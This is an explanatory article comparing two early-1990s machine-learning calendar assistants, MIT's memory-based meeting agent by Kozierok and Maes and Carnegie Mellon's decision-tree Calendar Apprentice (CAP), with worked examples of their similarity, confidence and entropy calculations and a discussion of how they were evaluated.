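# Learning apprentices for meeting scheduling at MIT and Carnegie Mellon

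## The scheduling task and the two projects

A learning apprentice for meeting scheduling is a calendar program that learns a person's scheduling habits from the decisions they make while using it. Two American research groups built such programs in the early 1990s. Robyn Kozierok and Pattie Maes, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Laboratory, wrote an agent that predicted how its user would respond to a meeting invitation. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the Calendar Apprentice, or CAP, which suggested the duration, location, day of the week and time of a new meeting. Each program started with little information about its user and learned the rest from a growing record of the user's actions.

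Scheduling meetings is clerical work, but a good secretary does it using a lot of knowledge about one person's habits and priorities. One professor might never meet anyone before ten, give doctoral students an hour and undergraduates half an hour, and reschedule almost any meeting for the head of the department. Another might keep Fridays free. A calendar program without such knowledge can store appointments but can't give advice about them.

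Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, called this the problem of knowledge acquisition, meaning how the agent gets the knowledge about its user that it needs in order to help. Mitchell (1991), in *Personal learning apprentices*, approached the same problem through its cost. He judged a number of personalized assistants impractical because their knowledge bases, the facts and rules the programs run on, were too expensive to develop and maintain. Knowledge about one professor's schedule is useful only to that professor, so its cost can't be spread over many users as the cost of a tax program can.

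### Three ways to supply the knowledge

In *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), Maes and Kozierok argued against two existing answers and proposed a third. Two years later, in the *Scientific American* article *Intelligent Software*, Maes described how each of the three would handle the small chore of sending an administrative assistant every e-mail message that contains the word "meeting".

The simplest approach is for the user to write a rule. For example, an executive can instruct the mail program to forward any message that contains a particular word. Malone and Lai's Oval, which began as Object Lens, let people build mail-sorting agents this way. Maes and Kozierok objected that the method requires too much of the user, who has to notice that an agent could help, create one, state the knowledge in an abstract language, and revise the rules whenever working habits change. Upkeep is a particular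 burden in scheduling because a rule about free afternoons becomes outdated when the user's timetable changes, whereas a rule for forwarding mail may hold for years.

Alternatively, an engineer can write down facts about the application and its users, from which the program infers what to do. In Maes's example, the facts are that people may have assistants, that this user has one named George, that an assistant should know the boss's meeting schedule, and that a message containing "meeting" may hold scheduling information. The program deduces that George should get a copy of such a message. Most researchers on intelligent interfaces favored this knowledge-based approach in the early 1990s. For example, UCEgo, Chin's agent for people having trouble with the UNIX operating system, used a large knowledge base about UNIX to offer unrequested information and correct misconceptions.

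Maes and Kozierok objected first that the engineer has to enter a huge amount of knowledge, little of which carries over to an agent for another application. The knowledge also stays the same once entered, so its errors and gaps remain, and the program does not adapt to one user's peculiarities or to changes in that user's habits. They also doubted that anyone could write down enough for a program to make sense of everything users do, since people do not always behave rationally and organizations change. Maes later added that people may find it hard to trust an agent that somebody else has instructed, and that after 40 years of attempts the approach had not yet produced a commercial agent.

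The objections about irrational users and sudden reorganizations also apply to a learning program, since no method can predict behavior that has no pattern. The objections about labor and rigidity are stronger, and they match Mitchell's worry about the cost of development and maintenance.

In the third approach, the program learns by recording what the user does and looking for regularities. Once it finds that the executive always forwards messages containing "meeting" to the assistant, it offers to forward the next one automatically. Nobody has to write a rule or encode facts about George. Maes and Kozierok modeled the arrangement on a new personal assistant, who may be of little use at first but takes over more of the work as they learn the employer's habits.

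The MIT researchers expected this slow start to help users trust the agent. Ben Shneiderman, a researcher on human-computer interaction, had argued that an agent that is sophisticated and autonomous from the first day would make its user feel a loss of control. An agent that improves gradually gives the user time to understand how it reaches its suggestions and to hand over tasks bit by bit. This argument is plausible, but the researchers had not tested it when they made it. Their first trials used simulated users, which could not show whether the agent gained people's trust.

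In practice, the three approaches also mix. Kozierok and Maes did the engineer's work of choosing by hand the thirty-two details that their agent recorded about each situation. They also considered letting users define further details in the programming language Lisp, a demanding form of user programming. Learning spares people from having to state their habits, but somebody still has to decide what the program records, and it can't learn a habit that depends on an unrecorded detail.

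Early evidence from Carnegie Mellon modestly favored learning. Mitchell reported that CAP could learn rules that performed about as well as hand-written ones for the two meeting features the group had tested by 1991. If the learned rules are as good, learning is the better choice because it saves the labor of writing rules by hand.

### When learning pays

Maes and Kozierok recommended learning only for applications that meet two conditions. Using the application has to involve a lot of repetitive behavior, because otherwise the program has no regularities to find. That behavior also has to differ widely between users. If it doesn't, as with standard spelling in a spelling checker, an engineer can encode the common pattern once for everybody, and the knowledge-based approach may well give better results.

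Scheduling suits a learning apprentice because the same students, colleagues and committees repeatedly ask for time, and two people with similar jobs may respond to them quite differently.

For the MIT simulation, Kozierok and Maes invented a research group consisting of a professor, her director and six students. They gave the members timetables, preferences and reasons to meet, and presented the resulting invitations and responses to a set of agents. One simulated user had fairly complex and unusual preferences, which should have made prediction hard. But this user also disliked setting up regular weekly meetings, so the user's agent had many fairly similar requests to learn from, which made accurate prediction easier. A standing weekly meeting may require only one decision, and so give a learning program only one example, however often the meeting takes place.

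Neither condition concerns how long a habit lasts, though Kozierok and Maes were aware that this could matter. They noted that schedules at a university change frequently and preferences for particular times change with them, while a person's more general preferences are less likely to shift. They planned to let users tell the agent that parts of their recent behavior would be a poorer guide to the future.

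### One meeting in the terms of machine learning

An *interface agent* is a program that helps a person use an application by suggesting or taking actions on that person's behalf. A *learning apprentice*, the term used at Carnegie Mellon, is an interactive assistant that learns by observing its user's decisions during routine use. Both terms fit both calendar programs, because the first refers to what a program does and the second to how it learns.

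A doctoral student asks a professor for an hour on Thursday at two o'clock, in the professor's office, to discuss a thesis chapter. The professor is free then and accepts. For a learning program, this event is a *training example*, which consists of a recorded decision and the *features* of the situation in which the user made it. Here the decision is "accept", and the features include who is asking, the topic, whether another meeting conflicts, and how much of the week meetings already take up.

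The calendar researchers generally used "feature" to mean an attribute, so "topic" is a feature and "thesis" is its value. *Glossary of Terms* (Kohavi and Provost, 1998), a list of definitions for the journal *Machine Learning*, defines a feature as an attribute together with its value, so "color" is an attribute and "color is blue" is a feature, but it notes that some authors use the two words as synonyms.

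A week later another doctoral student asks for an hour, and the program *predicts* that the professor will accept. The prediction is right if the professor accepts and wrong if the professor instead asks to move the meeting to Friday. *Accuracy* is the share of predictions that match the user's choice, so a program that correctly predicts thirty-five of the professor's fifty responses has an accuracy of 70 percent.

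Kohavi and Provost explain that a fair estimate of a program's accuracy normally requires testing it on examples it did not learn from. Otherwise it could score perfectly by looking up the answers. A calendar in daily use steadily supplies such examples, because the program can be tested on each new meeting before learning from it.

A program may also decline to predict. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which it makes a prediction. Withholding doubtful predictions lowers coverage but may raise accuracy. Kohavi and Provost point out that judging a program by its accuracy amounts to assuming that all errors are equally serious. If the professor chose two o'clock, suggestions of half past two and eight in the morning count as equally wrong.

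### Who built what, and when

The idea of giving computer users an agent is older than either calendar program. Maes and Kozierok credited it to people such as Nicholas Negroponte, who published *The Architecture Machine* in 1970, and Alan Kay, who wrote about software in *Scientific American* in 1984. From Kay's later work they took the phrase "indirect management", for a style of computing in which the person and the agent both initiate communication, monitor events and carry out tasks. The dominant style was direct manipulation, in which the user must start every task and monitor every event. In 1990 and 1991 Apple, Hewlett-Packard, Digital and the Japanese project FRIEND21 made videos of the interface agents they imagined. Kozierok and Maes thought the artificial intelligence of the day fell well short of what the videos depicted, and that knowledge acquisition was one important reason.

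CAP had a different predecessor, LEAP, which Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg described in 1985. LEAP was a learning apprentice for designing VLSI circuits, chips that hold very large numbers of transistors. CAP applied the apprentice idea to office work.

A secretary at Carnegie Mellon began using CAP in June 1991 to manage a faculty member's meeting calendar. That year Mitchell called it a prototype with only a fraction of the capabilities he envisioned, though it was already collecting training data regularly. He planned to give copies to other people to see whether it would adapt to them. CAP's developers described it as the first learning apprentice to enter routine use. They published results from initial field tests in 1992. Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues gave a later account in *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant*, published in the July 1994 issue of *Communications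 of the ACM*.

Kozierok and Maes presented their calendar agent at the 1993 International Workshop on Intelligent User Interfaces, in a paper with a 1992 copyright date. Their more general paper on learning interface agents, which also covered an agent for sorting e-mail, appeared in the proceedings of the 1993 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. Kozierok's master's thesis, *A learning approach to knowledge acquisition for intelligent interface agents* (1993), which Maes supervised, also covered the subject.

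By the time of the AAAI paper, seven MIT agents had worked through several months' worth of simulated meeting problems, and Maes and Kozierok were beginning to try the calendar agent on real users in their own office. They expected real users' inconsistencies to slow the learning. CAP's training data came from a working office from the start, so they are better evidence about actual habits. But the person using CAP was a secretary working on someone else's calendar, which complicates that evidence.

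### Answering an invitation and planning a meeting

The two groups also gave their programs different tasks. In the thesis meeting example, the student's invitation already has a day and a time when it reaches a professor who uses the MIT agent. The agent treats these as part of the situation and has to predict how the professor will respond. Kozierok and Maes allowed four responses: accept, decline, request a different time or date, or agree to attend part of the meeting, for instance because it overlaps with another.

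Now suppose the professor's secretary enters the same meeting into CAP. CAP has to find the day and time (Thursday at two o'clock), which were given before, as well as the place (the office) and the length (an hour).

The same accuracy therefore means different things in the two projects. Other things being equal, picking the right response out of four is easier than picking the right starting time from all those in a working day. Errors could also be more serious in the MIT project. When CAP made an unsuitable suggestion, the secretary had to correct it. The MIT design also let the agent respond without asking once its confidence passed a level set by the user, and a mistaken response of that kind could commit the professor to a meeting or turn away a visitor.

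The two tasks are related. The MIT agent could help find a time for a group meeting by predicting responses. Each participant's agent rated a candidate time by how its user would probably respond to an invitation. In later work at Carnegie Mellon, Oh and Smith treated starting a meeting and responding to a request as the same kind of decision, in which the user picks the action that best balances several aims, such as getting a preferred time and disturbing existing meetings as little as possible.

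## Predicting from remembered cases: the MIT agent

The MIT calendar agent predicts how its user will answer an invitation by finding similar situations in its memory and checking what the user did in them. This is memory-based learning, a technique that Stanfill and Waltz described in 1986. The agent makes each prediction directly from the stored cases, without forming a general rule such as "this professor declines meetings on Fridays".

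### Storing situations

After each action, the agent stores a training example with thirty-two features. Some describe the meeting itself, some describe any meetings that conflict with it, and the rest describe the user's schedule for that day and week. The agent also records actions such as initiating or rescheduling a meeting, but the version that Kozierok and Maes tested predicted only answers to invitations.

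Stanfill and Waltz's method is designed for features that take only a few values, but some features, such as the time already given to meetings that week, can take many. Kozierok and Maes therefore divided the ranges of these features into subranges by hand, though they thought a program should be able to do this.

A few features depend on separate ratings that the agent keeps for the importance of each colleague and the priority of each keyword in meeting descriptions. Maes and Kozierok gave the example of "initiator importance", which the agent fills in by looking up the rating of the person who sent the invitation. An invitation from one senior colleague can then resemble earlier invitations from another. Every rating starts at a neutral value, so at first this feature has the same value for every sender.

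### Measuring similarity

To measure how far a new situation is from each remembered one, the agent computes a distance for every feature, multiplies each distance by a weight, and adds up the results. Both the distances and the weights come from the user's past behavior.

Two values of a feature are close together if the user tends to respond to them in the same way. For example, suppose a professor has accepted 90 percent of invitations about theses and half of those about budgets, and declined the rest. *Experience with Rule Induction and k-Nearest Neighbor Methods for Interface Agents* (Payne, Edwards and Green, 1997) gives a version of the calculation for a mail-sorting agent that used Stanfill and Waltz's measure. For each possible response, the calculation squares the difference between the two values' shares, and then it adds up the squares. The distance between "thesis" and "budget"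 is therefore 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. If the professor treats seminars exactly like theses, the distance between those two topics is zero, even though the program doesn't represent what either word means.

The weight reflects how well a value has predicted the user's action. In the version that Payne and colleagues used, it depends on the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.82 for theses and 0.5 for budgets. The professor has responded more consistently to theses, so topic counts for more when the new invitation is about a thesis than about a budget. Maes and Kozierok gave sample weights for five of the calendar agent's features, ranging from 0.05 to 0.65. A mismatch on the feature with the highest weight would add thirteen times as much distance as an equal mismatch on the one with the lowest.

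With this method, the researchers don't have to decide how much each feature matters to each user. But it treats the features separately, even though some matter only in combination. For example, several of the thirty-two features describe a conflicting meeting, and these are irrelevant unless there is a conflict. Kozierok and Maes hoped to add a method for creating combined features automatically.

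Recomputing the distances and weights takes time that grows with the square of the number of stored cases, so Kozierok and Maes proposed doing it once a day, preferably overnight. A prediction takes much less time, because the agent only compares the new situation with each stored one. They also limited the number of stored cases, which keeps predictions fast and removes the oldest habits from memory.

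The two MIT papers differ on how much the overnight schedule delays learning. According to the earlier one, the agent can't learn from anything the user does until the next day. The AAAI paper explains that new cases enter the memory immediately and can affect predictions the same day, and that only the weights have to wait for the overnight update.

### From five cases to one prediction

The agent next takes the five closest cases. Each counts in favor of the action the user took in it, by an amount equal to 1 divided by its distance. Suppose that a doctoral student invites the professor to a meeting on Thursday, and that the five closest cases are the following (the distances are invented):

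| What the professor did | Distance | 1 / distance | Closer than 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Accepted | 3 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Declined | 4 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Accepted | 5 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Declined | 14 | 0.07 | No |

"Accept" scores 1.03 and "decline" scores 0.32, so the agent predicts that the professor will accept. One close case can outweigh several distant ones. For instance, a single refusal at distance 1 would beat three acceptances at distance 4, which together score 0.75.

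The agent then computes its confidence in the prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d/n) ÷ (D/N)) × t/5

Here d is the distance to the closest case with the predicted action, and n is how many of the five cases have that action and are closer than a cut-off, which Kozierok and Maes set at 12. D and N are the same quantities for cases with any other action, except that N is always at least 1. Finally, t is how many of the five cases are closer than the cut-off.

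In the example, d is 2 and n is 3. D is 4 and N is 1, because the refusal at distance 14 is too far away to count. The first part of the formula is therefore 1 − (2/3)/4, or about 0.83. Four of the five cases are within the cut-off, so the second part is 0.8, and the confidence is about 0.67.

The first part compares the evidence for the prediction with the evidence against it, and the second part lowers the confidence when the situation is unfamiliar. If the agent has seen only three invitations and the user accepted them all, no case has a different action, so the first part is 1. But the second part can't be more than 3/5, so the confidence is at most 0.6.

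An action can have the highest score and still get zero confidence. Suppose the closest case is an acceptance at distance 1, and the other four are refusals at distances 3, 4, 5 and 6. "Accept" scores higher, 1 to 0.95. But d/n is 1 and D/N is 0.75, so the confidence comes out negative, and the agent treats it as zero. Both MIT papers print the condition for this with the inequality sign reversed. That is presumably a slip, because it would remove the confidence from the predictions with the best support.

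Kozierok and Maes considered this estimate an advantage of their agent over CAP. But the estimate isn't a probability. The formula doesn't ensure that predictions with a confidence of 0.67 will be right two-thirds of the time, so the user has to learn from experience which values to rely on.

### Suggesting and acting

The user sets two confidence thresholds. The agent shows its suggestion when its confidence is above the lower, "tell-me" threshold. When its confidence is above the higher, "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and records the action in a report for the user to read later. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, the agent in the example would suggest accepting the student's invitation and leave the decision to the professor.

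Each kind of action has its own thresholds, so a user can require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. Users can also allow automatic responses only for meetings that are at least a certain time away. A small cartoon face in the corner of the screen changes expression to show, for example, that the agent is offering a suggestion or is unsure.

The agent can explain a suggestion by showing the past cases behind it. Maes and Kozierok argued that this suits users well because they already know the cases and don't have to learn an abstract language for rules.

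Fleming and Cohen, in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, criticized how this design handles ambiguous situations. Their example is from email, to which Maes's group also applied the method. A user files messages from David Fleming in one folder and messages about a hockey pool in another, then receives one from David Fleming about the hockey pool. The sender and the subject have almost equal weights, 0.90 and 0.88. The four closest messages are evenly split between the two folders, which score 2.272 for David and 2.201 for hockey. If all four messages are within the cut-off, the MIT formula gives a confidence of only about 0.04. The agent would probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice that the message was still waiting.

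Fleming and Cohen proposed that an agent should ask the user when two actions have similar scores, as long as the question is worth the interruption. The user would control this with a third threshold, for "bother". After the user answered, the agent would offer to turn the answer into an explicit rule.

The same problem can arise in a calendar, for instance when an important person suggests a time that the user usually refuses. Asking the user would give the agent information where its remembered cases conflict. But Fleming and Cohen's position paper has no measurements, so it doesn't establish how often such an agent would interrupt or whether people would tolerate the interruptions.

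### Learning from corrections

The agent stores each case with the action the user took, whether or not it predicted that action correctly. After a wrong prediction, it also explains the prediction and lets the user report that it gave too much or too little importance to a factor such as the sender, another participant or the topic. If the user identifies a cause, the agent adjusts the corresponding rating. Kozierok and Maes called this part of the method reinforcement learning.

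The size of the adjustment is a small constant multiplied by a number that depends on how far the prediction was from the user's action. To measure that distance, Kozierok and Maes ranked actions from negative to positive. Declining is very negative, asking for another time is moderately negative, accepting is moderately positive, and canceling or moving an existing meeting to make room for the new one is very positive.

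Suppose the agent predicts that the professor will decline a visitor's invitation, but she accepts and gives the visitor's importance as the reason. The visitor's rating goes up. It would have gone up less if the agent had predicted that she would ask for another time, since that is closer to accepting. If she instead declines an invitation that the agent predicted she would accept, and gives the topic's irrelevance as the reason, the topic's rating goes down.

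Corrections can speed up learning because a changed rating can affect every later comparison involving the same person or topic, whereas a new case directly affects a prediction only when it is among the five closest. However, the user has to diagnose the mistake correctly. A professor who accepted an invitation mainly because her afternoon was free might attribute her decision to the visitor's importance, and the agent would then overrate the visitor's next invitation.

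Users can also teach the agent by editing the ratings directly. The design in the AAAI paper also lets them train an agent with invented examples that leave most features open. With the mail agent, for instance, a user can create a message that specifies only the sender and drag it into a folder. The agent stores this as a case that matches any message from that sender.

Maes and Kozierok had not settled how much an invented case should count compared with real ones. Fleming and Cohen objected that a rule expressed as an invented case is only one more case for the agent to weigh. They wanted a separate list of firm rules that the agent would check first.

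### Proposing a time for a group

To find a time for a group meeting, the agents exchange structured e-mail messages.

The person calling the meeting gives a range of acceptable dates and times. That person's agent asks the other agents when their users are free, and lists every slot that suits everyone, with starting times 15 minutes apart. If there is no such slot, it looks for times when the people whose attendance is mandatory are free. It then asks each agent for its user's preference for each slot, from 0 to 100, and how important the user considers each of the other participants, from −100 to 100. Each agent derives the preference ratings from the response it predicts and the strength of that prediction.

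To score a slot, the organizer's agent multiplies each person's preference for it by the total importance that the others assign to that person, then adds the products. Suppose a professor has a total importance of 170 and two students have totals of 50 and 30. The professor rates Tuesday at 90 and Wednesday at 50, while both students rate Tuesday at 20 and Wednesday at 100. Tuesday scores 16,900 and Wednesday scores 16,500, so the agent proposes Tuesday, although two of the three people strongly prefer Wednesday.

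Many research groups may really choose their meeting times this way. But importance can be negative, and if a participant's total is below zero, the formula oddly scores a slot higher the less it suits them. The method also requires each agent to send the organizer's agent its user's ratings of colleagues, which many people would prefer to keep private.

### The test on simulated users

Kozierok and Maes based most of their simulated research group on real people and situations, but made up a few details because several of the real people had very similar preferences. The simulation let them test months of scheduling in a short time.

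Plots of the results for seven agents show the confidence of each prediction and whether it was right. The plots omit each agent's first five predictions because these were essentially random. After that, errors became much less frequent. Confidence in correct predictions began to rise, while confidence in incorrect ones stayed low. The three agents whose users had well-defined but fairly complex habits improved fairly steadily.

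Neither MIT paper gives an overall percentage of correct predictions, which makes the result hard to judge. If a simulated user accepted almost every invitation, for example, an agent could do well by always predicting "accept". The plot for the agent that Maes and Kozierok chose as representative also covers only about fifty predictions, so even a percentage for the later ones would be imprecise.

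The separation between confident and doubtful predictions may matter more in practice than overall accuracy. If most errors have low confidence, a user can hide them by setting the tell-me threshold just above them. Kozierok and Maes drew possible thresholds on one agent's plot and planned to show similar graphs to real users. But they drew these thresholds after seeing which predictions were right, while a user has to choose thresholds from past predictions and hope that later ones follow the same pattern.

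The researchers also asked the agents twice, about one-third and two-thirds of the way through the test, to propose a time within a single week for a meeting of the entire group. The first proposal was convenient for everyone. The second was less convenient for two people, but they could accept it, and the researchers checked by hand that no available time would have suited the whole group better. The procedure worked both times, but two trials are too few to establish how often it would choose badly.

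Simulated users are useful for testing whether a learning method can work at all and for comparing designs quickly. Weber and Pollack (2005), in *Simulating Users to Support the Design of Activity Management Systems*, made this case for PTIME, a later calendar manager that also learned its user's preferences. They noted that busy executives are unlikely to put up with unfinished software. Their experiment compared two kinds of feedback from twenty simulated users, who each received twenty meeting requests a day. When the user identified each mistake, the program took about 500 simulated days to learn the preferences exactly, but fewer than 30 to bring errors down to a quarter of the requests. When the user gave only an overall score, the average number of errors didn't reach zero until close to day 3,000, which is too long for a test on real people.

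However, a simulated user behaves only as its designers decide. Weber and Pollack admitted that some of their assumptions were unrealistic, such as that the preparation a meeting needs doesn't depend on its type or importance. They also noted that a simulation can't show which kind of feedback real users would prefer.

Another weakness of the MIT test was that the same researchers chose the agent's features and wrote the users' responses. They may have based the responses mainly on things the agent could observe, such as timetables and preferred hours. A real professor might decline a meeting because of a sick child or an argument with the organizer, which none of the thirty-two features would record. Invented users also could not become irritated by suggestions or misdiagnose an error. The AAAI paper gives no results from the office tests with real users.

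### Evidence from real mail

Studies of email come closer to testing the method on real behavior. Kozierok and Maes had argued that memory-based learning might predict better than methods such as CAP's, because turning examples into general rules loses information. Payne and colleagues compared the two approaches on 408 real messages that belonged in twelve mailboxes. A program that learned rules chose the right mailbox 65 percent of the time on average, compared with 57 percent for their memory-based program, so keeping every detail of past cases does not guarantee better predictions.

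The comparison isn't conclusive for calendars, since the task was different and Payne and colleagues had modified the method. But their explanation for one of the failures also applies to the MIT agent. Their program used the ten closest messages, and it did badly on a mailbox with few messages because messages from other mailboxes could outnumber the relevant ones. The calendar agent uses only five cases and gives closer ones more weight, which should reduce the problem. Still, if a professor has agreed to attend part of a meeting only twice, at least three of the five cases will record some other response.

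In *Collaborative Interface Agents*, Lashkari, Metral and Maes tested the MIT method on about 100 real email messages from each of two graduate students, collected over three days. One student's agent, starting with no experience, needed about 40 examples before it could consistently offer suggestions, even with the tell-me threshold as low as 0.1. It made several mistakes early on, and several more near the end when a new pattern appeared in the student's behavior. When it could consult the other student's more experienced agent, it made accurate and confident suggestions from the start.

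These students received enough mail to provide 40 examples in little more than a day. Meeting invitations are much less frequent. If a calendar agent also needed 40 examples, someone who received two invitations a day would wait about four working weeks for regular suggestions.

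## Learning rules overnight: Carnegie Mellon's Calendar Apprentice

Unlike the MIT agent, CAP forms general rules. Every night it produces a list of if-then rules from its user's recent meetings, and the next day it uses them to make suggestions.

### Entering a meeting

Suppose the professor's secretary adds the doctoral student's thesis meeting to the calendar. CAP prompts for the details one field at a time. The secretary enters the type of event (here a meeting, but it could be a seminar or a course) and the student's name. CAP then suggests a duration, such as 60 minutes, which the secretary accepts or replaces. It suggests a day, a start time and a location in the same way.

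An answer in one field can affect the suggestion in another. CAP used the day of the week to predict the start time, as Blum (1997) noted in *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, which tested other learning methods on CAP's records. Suppose the professor sees students in the morning on Fridays and in the afternoon on other days. If the secretary changes the suggested Thursday to Friday, CAP can suggest a morning time.

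CAP records the value that ends up in the calendar, whether or not it suggested that value. It therefore gets a training example whether the secretary accepts a suggestion or corrects it, and the secretary does no extra work. CAP also doesn't need anyone to diagnose its mistakes, whereas the MIT agent requires its users to do so.

However, an accepted suggestion is weaker evidence of a habit than a typed correction. A secretary who doesn't mind whether a meeting lasts 30 or 60 minutes may accept CAP's suggestion of 60 because it is already filled in. CAP then stores 60 as the user's decision, which makes it more likely to suggest 60 again.

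### What a record contains

The user enters some of the features in a record, such as the type of event. CAP captures others from the state of the calendar when the user adds the meeting, and infers the rest from facts it has about the attendees, such as their positions and departments.

Blum printed one record from Tom Mitchell's own calendar, with the twelve features that CAP used to predict a meeting's location. Seven of them have values:

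| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Meeting |
| Number of attendees | 1 |
| Single attendee? | Yes |
| Attendee's position | Faculty |
| Attendee's department | Computer science |
| Attendee in the user's group? | No |
| At lunchtime? | No |
| Location (the user's decision) | Room dh4301c |

The other five are empty, mostly because they don't apply. For example, a meeting between two people has no seminar name and no speaker whose department CAP could look up.

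The inferred features let CAP apply what it has learned to new people. When a graduate student asks for a meeting for the first time, CAP can base its suggestion on earlier meetings with other graduate students, which it could not do from the student's name alone. But somebody has to supply the facts about each person, so CAP's developers still had to enter some knowledge. When CAP has no facts about a visitor, these features are empty.

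Most of the values are words, and nobody can list them all in advance because new seminars start and meetings move to rooms the user has never booked. CAP can't suggest a new room until it appears in at least one training example.

### Growing a decision tree

Each night CAP takes the 180 most recent meetings, a number its designers chose by experiment, and picks 120 at random. It uses these to grow a decision tree for each field it predicts. A decision tree is a series of questions about an example that leads to a prediction. CAP grows its trees with ID3, a method Ross Quinlan described in 1986.

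ID3 starts with all the training examples in one group and looks for the feature that best separates them by outcome. To compare features, it uses *entropy*, a measure of how mixed a group is:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the group with a particular outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The entropy is 0 if every meeting in the group lasted an hour, 1 bit if half lasted an hour and half lasted 30 minutes, and 2 bits if the meetings were split equally among four durations.

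The *information gain* of a feature is the amount by which entropy falls when ID3 divides the group according to that feature:

information gain = entropy before the split − average entropy after it

The average gives each new group a weight in proportion to its size.

Suppose CAP has 16 past meetings, of which eight lasted 60 minutes and eight lasted 30. The entropy is 1 bit. ID3 could divide the meetings by the attendees' position or by whether there was a single attendee (the numbers are invented):

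| Feature | Value | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Student | 7 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Position | Faculty | 1 | 7 | 0.54 |
| Single attendee? | Yes | 6 | 4 | 0.97 |
| Single attendee? | No | 2 | 4 | 0.92 |

Splitting by position reduces the average entropy from 1 to 0.54, a gain of 0.46 bits. Splitting by whether there was a single attendee reduces it only to 0.95, a gain of 0.05 bits. ID3 therefore makes position the first question in the tree.

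ID3 then repeats the procedure within each group, and stops when all the meetings in a group have the same outcome or when no remaining feature separates them. In the student group, seven meetings lasted an hour and one lasted 30 minutes. If the student in the short meeting was the only one from outside the professor's research group, ID3 will add a question about group membership, which separates the outcomes perfectly. The professor may give outsiders less time, but one meeting is very little evidence for that, and it may have been short only because the student had to catch a bus.

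### From a tree to a list of rules

CAP next turns each path through the tree into a rule. One path in the example becomes "if the attendee is a student and belongs to the user's group, then the duration is 60 minutes". CAP then removes conditions that don't make the rule more accurate.

CAP can test a rule's condition on the 60 recent meetings it left out when growing the tree. Suppose six of those meetings were with students. Four of the students belonged to the professor's group, and three of their four meetings lasted an hour. The meetings with the two students outside the group also lasted an hour. With the group condition, the rule is right in three cases out of four, or 75 percent. Without it, the rule is right in five out of six, or 83 percent, and applies to more meetings, so CAP should drop the condition.

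Removing conditions from rules is easier than removing questions from a tree. A question near the top of a tree is part of every path below it, so deleting it changes all of those paths. When the paths are separate rules, CAP can drop a condition from one rule and keep it in another.

The shortened rules may overlap. A meeting with a student from another department could match one rule that gives 60 minutes and another that gives 30. CAP adds the new rules to those from previous nights, updates the statistics, and ranks all the rules by measured accuracy. It then takes its suggestion from the highest-ranked rule that matches the meeting.

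An old rule can therefore remain in use after the meetings it came from are no longer among the latest 180. By contrast, a case stops affecting the MIT agent's predictions once the agent deletes it.

Mitchell and colleagues published some of CAP's rules along with how often each had been correct. One rule suggests 60 minutes for a meeting with a student, and it had been correct in 51 of 86 cases, or 59 percent. The secretary would have had to correct about two suggestions in five. Such a rule can still be worth keeping if CAP has nothing better to offer for these meetings, since the secretary only has to correct a wrong suggestion. With 86 cases, the usual statistical formula shows that the rule's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 70 percent.

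Short records are a bigger problem for the ordering. If CAP ranked rules by percentage correct alone, a rule that had been right in both of its two attempts would rank above one that had been right in 51 of 86.

Most of CAP's rules are quite short, according to Blum, whose own program looked for rules with exactly two conditions. In Mitchell's records, Blum's program gave high weight to a rule that a meeting with a single attendee from the electrical and computer engineering department lasts 30 minutes. Another such rule was that a meeting with faculty from outside Carnegie Mellon lasts an hour. The program weighted its rules differently from CAP, so these weights aren't accuracy records like the 51 out of 86. But anyone who knows the professor can read either rule and judge whether it is plausible.

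The whole procedure is too slow to repeat after every meeting, so CAP runs it at night. A decision made in the morning can't contribute to a new rule until the following day. The AAAI paper describes the MIT agent as able to use new cases the same day.

### From a weekday to a date

CAP's rules for the day predict a weekday, such as Thursday. Predicting a date wouldn't be useful, since habits recur and each date occurs only once. But the calendar entry needs a date, so the program has to convert the weekday to one, most simply by taking the next Thursday.

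A learned rule may suggest a time that is already taken. A rule that students come at two o'clock describes what usually happens, so it can be a good rule even if another meeting occupies two o'clock this week. Ordinary calendar software can check for conflicts and find another free slot without learning anything.

A full calendar also affects what CAP learns. Suppose the professor prefers to see students on Thursdays, but the next Thursday is full, so the secretary books Friday. CAP records Friday, and a prediction of Thursday counts as an error even though it matched the professor's preference. If Thursdays are often full, CAP's new trees will increasingly predict Friday. That may be the more useful suggestion, but it reflects the professor's workload as much as any preference.

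### Why decision trees

*A Personal Learning Apprentice* (Dent, Boticario and colleagues, 1992) describes a version of CAP from before the developers settled on decision trees. It had two competing learning methods, a decision tree and a neural network. A neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns by adjusting the numerical strength of the connections. Summarizing these early results, Kozierok and Maes wrote that the learning programs often did better than hand-coded ones. Mitchell had reported a weaker result in 1991, that learned rules were about as good as hand-written ones.

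The neural network was no more accurate than the decision tree. Blum reports that CAP's designers also tried other kinds of decision tree, and that none of the alternatives performed better. The designers preferred trees because people can read the resulting rules.

The similar accuracy is not surprising. Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991) compared ID3 with neural networks on five large sets of real data. Networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method, were slightly more accurate overall but took much longer to train. The networks' advantage seemed greatest on numerical data. Calendar records consist mainly of words, so CAP had less to gain from a network. Training time also mattered more for CAP than for a program that learns once, because CAP learned again every night.

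The case for readability was strong at the time. Craven (1996) called the models that neural networks learn notoriously difficult to understand. A network that has learned to suggest an hour for meetings with students has no single part that corresponds to that rule. The developers could measure the network's overall accuracy, but they couldn't track the rule's accuracy separately or delete the rule.

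Craven's work also shows that a developer could use an accurate network and still get a readable account of it. His algorithm, Trepan, queries a trained network many times and grows a decision tree that approximates its answers. The tree may therefore be wrong about the network in places, whereas CAP's rules directly produce its suggestions. Extracting a tree would have made sense for CAP only if the network had predicted better than the rules.

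### Choosing which features to use

ID3 worked badly when it was given every available attribute and relied on information gain to pick out the useful ones. In *Greedy attribute selection*, Caruana and Freitag (1994) found that ID3 and its successor C4.5 did poorly on new meetings when they could use all the attributes, in two prediction tasks from the calendar data.

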